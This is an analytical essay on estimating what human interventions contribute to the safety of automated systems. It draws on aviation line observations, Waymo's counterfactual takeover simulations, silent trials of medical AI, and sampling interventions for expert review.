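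LOSA observers can describe good work in a written narrative, but Holbrook and colleagues complain that this captures it haphazardly and is cumbersome to analyse. In the Day-to-Day survey, which the British and Irish air traffic services use, observers look directly for good practice in five areas, including visual scanning, active listening and "defensive controlling". The fixed areas make the observations easier to compare, but the survey would not record other ways in which a controller prevents trouble.

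Even an observer who is looking for anticipation may not recognise it. Mumaw, Billman and Holbrook (2021), in *How Do Different Knowledge Frameworks Help Us Learn from Aviation Line Observations?*, explain that observers can start writing when an error or alarm occurs, but anticipation often has no visible trigger, so they have to infer an intention. In one of their examples, a pilot sees that a colleague is overwhelmed with radio calls while taxiing and has the relief pilot complete the checklist instead. An observer who didn't notice the radio calls would see only a checklist being completed. The intention may also form long before the action, so two observers could disagree about when the event began or whether it was one event or two.

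American Airlines tries to reduce such disagreements with a shared codebook. Informa Markets (2021) reports that the codebook links specific behaviours to four broader ones, and that the airline had data from about 100 observed flights by mid-2020. NASA lists similar programmes at Japan Airlines, Southwest and Cathay Pacific. The Flight Safety Foundation promotes the idea as Learning from All Operations. This is a broad approach to safety rather than a single instrument, so what it records and costs depends on which of these methods an organisation uses.

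Cued think-aloud gets closer to what people intended. In the study Holbrook presented in 2024, 12 crews of Boeing 737 pilots flew simulated arrivals into Charlotte. In one scenario, thunderstorms were moving around the airport while a passenger had barricaded himself in the lavatory. The next day, each crew watched a video of its flight. The researchers paused the video after every minute so that both pilots could describe what they had been doing and thinking.

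Two analysts divided one crew's account into 100 statements. They judged that 33 described thinking an observer could not readily have seen, and 20 described helpful actions that formal training doesn't directly cover. One first officer rested his arm on the thrust levers to feel whether the automation moved them. A first officer also checked the upcoming route points himself, although the flight computer already held them. A log would record that task as done by the automation, but a person was repeating much of the mental work as a check.

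These percentages come from a single crew and may not hold for the other 11 crews. Pilots who see a good outcome on video may also remember foreseeing more than they did. The method is expensive if it requires a simulator, though Holbrook suggests adding it to existing simulator training or using animated replays of real flights.

Incident reports take less effort to collect because people have already written them. Feldman, Barshi and colleagues (2021), in *Reports of Resilient Performance*, looked for resilient behaviour in NASA's archive of more than 1.5 million reports. Keyword searches worked poorly. In one report, a first officer guessed which runway the controllers would assign and planned for it during cruise, but the text contained neither "anticipate" nor "learn". The researchers also found that the same action could fit both the anticipating and learning categories, so counts depend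 on the coding rules.

More recent projects try to automate this reading. *Uncovering Resilient Behavior* (2025) uses the same archive to study which resilient behaviours accompany which kinds of safety event. A team from Embry-Riddle and NASA is applying speech recognition and language analysis to the simulator videos and the pilots' commentaries on them, and is developing a language model to search accident reports for good decisions. According to Aviation Week, directors of the programmes at American and Southwest say they have seen results, but the article gives no figures from the airlines or the video study.

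Software that analyses only what pilots say during a flight would, like an observer, miss what they think but don't say. One of the researchers told Embry-Riddle that pilots often think something different from what they are saying, which is why the recorded commentaries are so useful. NASA's *Psychophysiological Research Methods to Assess Airline Flight Crew Resilient Performance* describes a plan for LOSA experts and American's observers to both assess simulator recordings. If they assess the same flights, the comparison could show how much of the good work each method misses.

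### Leveson's objection to Safety-II

Much of this research draws on Safety-II, Hollnagel's proposal to study how things go right as well as wrong. Nancy Leveson, an aeronautics professor at MIT, writes in *Safety III* (2020) that Safety-I, his description of earlier practice, has little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. A later version (2026) argues that no industry has ever relied mainly on analysing accidents after the fact, because the emphasis has always been on preventing them. *The Emperor has no clothes* (Cooper, 2020) also criticises Safety-II, along with related movements such as resilience engineering.

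Aviation history partly supports Leveson. LOSA observers were studying normal flights well before NASA's report, and the 20% figure comes from their work. But Holbrook and colleagues already acknowledge that risk assessments look ahead to what could go wrong. They object that these methods don't systematically study what happens every day. Leveson's point about prevention doesn't refute this, because an engineer can work hard to prevent accidents while knowing little about how the crew makes the design work.

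Leveson also objects to relying on people to adapt. As Surfing Complexity's *Safe by design* (2020) summarises the dispute, she thinks that if a system needs human adaptation to be safe, its engineers have failed to control the hazards properly. Resilience engineers reply that no design is ever complete, so people will have to fill the gaps whether or not anyone planned for it. Provan, Woods and colleagues call the corresponding ways to manage safety "centralized control" and "guided adaptability" in *Safety II professionals*. Hollnagel doesn't appear to have answered Leveson directly.

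Resilience engineers and Leveson both have reason to want a record of people's adaptations, but they would use it differently. Suppose observers find that on 300 of 1,000 flights, crews slow down early at the same point on an arrival route. A resilience engineer might teach the other crews to do it too. Someone following Leveson's argument might instead redesign the route so that no crew needs to. When many people make the same adjustment in the same place, redesign is probably the better remedy, because the problem is predictable. Redesign helps much less with unpredictable events, such as a passenger falling sick or an unexpected storm.

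### Measuring without trained observers

Most workplaces that use automation have no equivalent of LOSA. A company with five delivery robots can't hire a team of observers, and it doesn't have enough data to train a neural network to recognise trouble that never happened. But it can use the replay method, which needs only a recording and someone to ask questions.

Suppose the company records its dispatcher's screen and picks 20 hours at random. The next day, an interviewer plays back each hour, pausing after every minute to ask the dispatcher what she was thinking. If each minute of recording leads to two minutes of talk, an hour takes three hours to review, so the whole sample takes 60 hours of the dispatcher's time and 60 of the interviewer's.

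If the dispatcher describes 12 preventive actions in the sample, such as steering robots away from the school, the estimated rate is 60 per 100 hours on duty. In the previous section's example, staff gave 50 logged answers in 100 hours, so the log would miss more than half of the dispatcher's helpful-looking actions. With only 12 cases, the uncertainty from chance alone puts the rate between roughly 30 and 105 per 100 hours, even if the actions occur independently. The company still wouldn't know how many robots would have got stuck without these actions.

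The same method could help with AI agents. If a developer splits a job into three because the agent lost track last time, the log shows three successes but not her decision to split the job. A screen recording would show her splitting it, and she could explain why.

NASA's interview technique requires even fewer resources. A manager can ask about one specific event from the past week instead of asking how often staff help the automation. A report form can include a field for what kept a problem from getting worse, so that people don't have to decide whether routine work is worth mentioning. Neither method gives a reliable rate, but both can reveal kinds of work that nobody thought to log.

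Trust is the hardest part of LOSA to copy. A nurse who tapes spare bar codes to a cart, or a developer who runs an unapproved script, may be doing preventive work that breaks a rule. If they could be disciplined for answering honestly, they will probably describe the procedure instead of what they do. LOSA's protections required airlines and unions to cooperate, and a company that skips those protections may carefully record work-as-imagined instead of work-as-done.

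## How can one estimate what the automation would have done without help?

Even a complete count of interventions wouldn't show how much harm people prevented. Some interventions are unnecessary because the automation was about to act correctly, and others come too late to change the result.

To know what people contributed, you need the automation's unaided performance, the p in the formula for S. Nobody can observe it in a case where someone stepped in, because the automation did not finish the task. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) describes the same problem in research on traffic prediction, where a real drive has only one outcome, so there is no record of what a different action would have led to. Any estimate therefore depends on an assumption about what would have happened without the intervention.

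### Replaying the moment in simulation

Waymo did this when most of its cars still had a trained operator in the driver's seat. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, covered 6.1 million miles that its cars drove with operators around Phoenix, Arizona, in 2019, and 65,000 miles without anyone behind the wheel up to September 2020. After each takeover, the company simulated what would have happened if the operator had left the car alone:

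1. The simulation starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover. It runs the software version the car was using that day on the recorded sensor data.
2. Analysts check whether the simulated car would overlap at any moment with the recorded path of another road user.
3. If it would, they replace that recorded path with a model of how a person would have braked or swerved.
4. If the two still touch, they estimate how severe the collision would have been.

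The third step is needed because other people react to the car. Suppose a car slows down for a pedestrian near a crossing, and the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross and speeds the car up again. The driver behind never had to brake. If the simulated car keeps slowing while the driver behind follows the recorded path, the simulation shows a rear-end crash that a real driver would probably have avoided. *DRARL* (2025), a paper on learning from takeovers, adds that software trained against such fixed recordings may become more dangerous, because it adapts to one sequence of movements.

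The cars had 20 real contacts, and the simulations produced 27 more. A contact was any touch, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car. Schwall and colleagues report the 47 events as 18 actual and 29 simulated because, for two of the real contacts, they counted the worse, simulated version instead. In both cases, the operator had taken over too late to prevent the contact but apparently made it milder.

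Of the 47 real and simulated contacts, one real contact happened with nobody behind the wheel. The other 46 come from the 6.1 million miles driven with operators, who prevented 27 of them, a recovery rate of about 0.59. The recorded rate was 3.1 contacts per million miles, and the estimated rate without the operators' help was 7.5. Operators seem to have mattered most in the more serious cases, since 13 of the 17 events with at least a 10% chance of injury were simulated, compared with 16 of the 30 in which no injury would be expected. None of the 47 reached the two most severe categories.

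More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no contact in simulation. The total number of takeovers isn't given, but the 29 that did lead to simulated contact were less than 0.1% of it, so there were more than 29,000, or at least one every 210 miles. Waymo's definition included every switch out of automated mode, so many were probably routine. Counting each one as a prevented crash would have overstated the operators' contribution about a thousandfold.

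The simulated contacts depend on assumptions about other people. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane at night. The simulated Waymo braked to a stop, and the other car hit it at 29 miles an hour, because the researchers assumed that the other driver was too impaired or tired to swerve. They acknowledge that some simulated collisions might not have happened, and that some near misses might have been collisions if the other driver had been distracted. Their procedure may undercount contacts, however, because only cases with overlapping paths reached the third step, so modelling people's reactions could remove contacts but not add them.

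The most direct check is to remove the operators and compare the results with the estimate. At the estimated 7.5 contacts per million miles, the 65,000 driverless miles should have produced about half a contact. They produced one, but this is too little data to test the estimate. Waymo's cars have since driven many more miles with nobody on board, though with newer software and with remote agents still answering questions.

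The estimate can depend heavily on the choice of simulator. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes a pilot run in which simulated drivers followed a braking car. The standard model of a following driver produced no collisions, because it keeps very large gaps. A company that used this model to replay takeovers in which the car ahead had braked might conclude that all of them were unnecessary.

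*Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested AI models that generate video of how a traffic scene might continue. Starting from half a second before real accidents, two of these models generated a collision in only 9% and 12% of their predicted futures. A third model, which the researchers had trained on accidents, did so in 86%. But it also generated collisions in 8% of futures for similar-looking footage in which no accident happened. At that rate, it would predict about 800 false collisions for 10,000 takeovers that were all needless. On a separate set of ordinary driving clips, its rate was at most 1%, which would still produce up to 100 false collisions.

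Waymo still combines real and simulated events. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 criteria that the company uses to decide whether to release new software. For one, Waymo predicts a collision rate per million miles from observed and simulated collisions and near-collisions, and compares it with a human benchmark at each level of severity. Another covers cars that stop improperly, get stranded or hold up traffic. After a release, Waymo monitors whether the cars perform as predicted, which is a better check than 65,000 miles could provide. However, the paper gives no targets or results, and its description of the collision criterion doesn't specify whether the simulations remove remote agents' answers as well as test drivers' takeovers.

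### Running the system silently

A company can also let the automation make a proposal that nobody sees, and later compare it with what happened. Medical researchers call this a silent trial or shadow mode. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports on a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London. From January to June 2024, it made a prediction for each of 1,052 admissions. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians couldn't see them, so the model couldn't influence when children went home.

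*Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* used the same arrangement for software in Britain's National Health Service. Radiologists worked as usual, and the researchers reviewed the software's output afterwards. This method suits X-rays because the software's output doesn't affect whether a tumour is present.

The method is weaker when the person's action affects the result. Suppose silent software predicts that a patient won't develop sepsis, a doctor gives antibiotics, and the patient stays well. Either the software was right or the antibiotics worked, and the record can't show which. *AI as an intervention*, a paper on judging medical AI by patients' outcomes, suggests off-policy evaluation as a possible supplement. This method uses past decisions to estimate how patients would have fared under a different policy. It can work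 only if doctors sometimes made the other choice for similar patients.

Timing can show whether the software might have spotted a problem without help. A sepsis warning that comes after a doctor has ordered antibiotics adds little, and may even be based on the order, which reflects the doctor's own suspicion. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* compared the timing of a commercial model's warnings with signs that clinicians had already recognised sepsis, such as orders for antibiotics, lactate tests and cultures. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the model scored 0.80 to 0.90 at four US sites when the evaluation accounted for these signs, and 0.82 to 0.92 when it did not. Among patients it correctly flagged, its median lead over the clinicians ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours, but at one site a quarter of these warnings came with almost no lead.

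Another difficulty is that a score based on stored proposals can overrate an AI agent on tasks with many steps. If a developer corrects the agent's third step, its later proposals start from the corrected work. They may all be good even though the agent alone would have continued from its mistake.

Researchers have not agreed on how to run silent trials. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 suitable studies from 2015 to 2025 among 891 articles. It also found wide differences in how researchers described and justified them, and no formal guidelines. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that the measures of success also varied greatly, so two tools that both "passed a silent trial" may have passed very different tests.

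*Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends silent deployment to find out how accurate a model is at a particular hospital and how many alerts staff would receive. It recommends randomised comparisons, where feasible, to test whether people and software together improve care.

### Withholding help on purpose

In a simulator, a company can withhold help without endangering anyone. It could place a simulated delivery robot in front of a blocked pavement and run the scene with an immediate answer from a dispatcher, with an answer after a minute, and with no answer. The runs with a delayed answer would also show what happens when staff fall behind. Researchers already compare actions this way in driving simulators. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* describes a benchmark in which each case has three runs of the same simulated world: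 one with the original driving, one with different driving, and one without the hazard.

A rerun may not reproduce the original situation exactly. *BranchDrive* (2026), a dataset of simulated driving that compares actions in this way, used the same route, scenario and random seed each time, but couldn't restore the simulator's full internal state. Its hazards also don't represent everything a car encounters on the road. A robot company would have the same problem, since its engineers can only simulate the obstacles they think of. Ten reruns of one blocked pavement also can't be counted as ten independent cases.

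On real streets, the company could vary the number of staff at random, tossing a coin before each shift to decide whether one or two dispatchers work. The Polish colonoscopy centres similarly used software on randomly scheduled days. Without randomization, managers would probably schedule the second dispatcher for busy or icy days, and extra staff would then appear to cause failures.

Running some shifts with one dispatcher instead of two is acceptable only where the worst likely result is something like a late parcel. The comparison measures what the second dispatcher contributes, not what would happen with nobody on duty. It is also unlikely to detect changes in rare harms. If having only one dispatcher doubled harms from 10 to 20 per million tasks, the company would have less than an even chance of seeing a statistically clear difference after a million tasks under each arrangement. If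 late deliveries rose from 2% to 3%, about 4,000 deliveries under each arrangement would usually be enough to detect the rise, though somewhat more may be needed because deliveries on the same shift share the same weather.

### Judging a sample of interventions

Experts can review past interventions without a simulator and without withholding help. Suppose a company's robots complete one million tasks, with 10 recorded harms and 10,000 logged interventions. Reviewers examine 400 randomly chosen interventions and judge that 20 of them averted harm, which is 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.3% to 7.6%.

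If 5% of all 10,000 interventions averted a harm, people prevented about 500 harms, with a range of 330 to 760. Adding the 10 harms that still happened gives an unaided rate of about 510 per million tasks, 51 times the recorded rate. The low end of the range gives 340 per million, which is 34 times the recorded rate. If reviewers find that interventions caused some of the 10 recorded harms, the company should subtract those from the unaided estimate, but that would hardly change the result.

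The 5% was made up for the example, and real shares can be far lower. In Waymo's simulations, fewer than one takeover in 1,000 prevented a contact or made one less severe.

A more efficient sample would concentrate on interventions in which a person changed the robot's plan. Suppose there were 1,000 of these, and in the other 9,000 interventions the person confirmed the plan. If all 500 averted harms were among the changes, a sample of 400 changes would narrow the estimate to between about 450 and 550. The company would still have to review some confirmations to check that they averted no harm.

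These intervals cover only sampling error. The reviewers' mistakes can matter more, and a high rate of agreement can hide them. Suppose a second reviewer looks at the same 400 cases and marks 40 as averting harm, including 15 of the first reviewer's 20. The two agree on 370 cases, or 92.5%, because most cases are easy. But the first reviewer's judgments imply 500 averted harms and the second's imply 1,000. Counting only the cases that both marked gives 375, and counting every case that either marked gives 1,125. The company should publish all four estimates beside the agreement rate and have the reviewers discuss the 30 disputed cases. The reviewers may end up agreeing on a wrong answer, so the company should also keep their original judgments in the record.

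Reviewers may also be influenced by hindsight, because they know that someone stepped in and may assume there was a good reason. The company can reduce this by stopping each recording just before the intervention and asking what the robot would have done next. It can also mix in recordings of moments when nobody intervened and no harm followed. If reviewers predict harm in 3% of these harmless recordings, they are probably also crediting people with some rescues that weren't needed. If the same error rate applies to the interventions, and reviewers missed no real rescues, only about 2% of interventions averted harm, and the estimate falls from 500 averted harms to about 200. The correction may still be too small, because moments without an intervention are probably easier to judge.

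Adding up individual judgments can also understate the effect of removing all help. A reviewer judges what would have happened if one person had not answered one robot while everyone else kept helping. If nobody answered any robot, the stuck ones would block others, as Waymo's cars did in San Francisco, and the total could be worse than 510.

The estimate also removes only logged interventions. The reviewers' scenario still includes help from a dispatcher who routes robots around a school before the children come out, and from whoever cleaned the cameras that morning. The expected harm rate of 510 is therefore probably too low for a robot with no human support. Replay interviews can show how often staff do such preventive work, but reviewers would find it even harder to judge how much harm it averted, because there may be no moment at which to stop the recording.

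### What a complete report would contain

Some companies already publish one of the figures a buyer or regulator would need. In late 2024, Aurora reported that over 80% of the commercial loads on its Dallas–Houston route needed no on-site support. It expected about 90% when it started driving without anyone on board, and never 100%, because someone has to go out to the truck to replace a blown tyre. This helps estimate the cost of roadside crews. But the 80% could include trucks that received remote guidance, and the percentage doesn't show what would have happened to the other loads without support.

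A complete report needs five lines. For the invented company, suppose that each intervention takes three minutes, that staff are on duty for 2,000 hours in total, and that they are busy 80% of the time in the busiest hour:

| Line | Figure |
|---|---|
| Joint result | 10 harms per million tasks |
| Unaided estimate | About 510 harms per million tasks without logged interventions (95% interval 340–770) |
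| Intervention rate | 10,000 per million tasks, or 1 in 100 |
| Human time per task | 1.8 seconds handling interventions, 7.2 seconds on duty |
| Reserve capacity | Requests in the busiest hour could rise by 25% before staff fell behind |

The second line also needs a note on the method, the number of cases and how far the reviewers disagreed. If the company replayed the same 400 interventions in simulation and found that only 8 had averted harm, the estimate for the automation without help would be 210 instead of 510. The company should then publish both estimates, since neither method can be used to tell which is closer to the truth.
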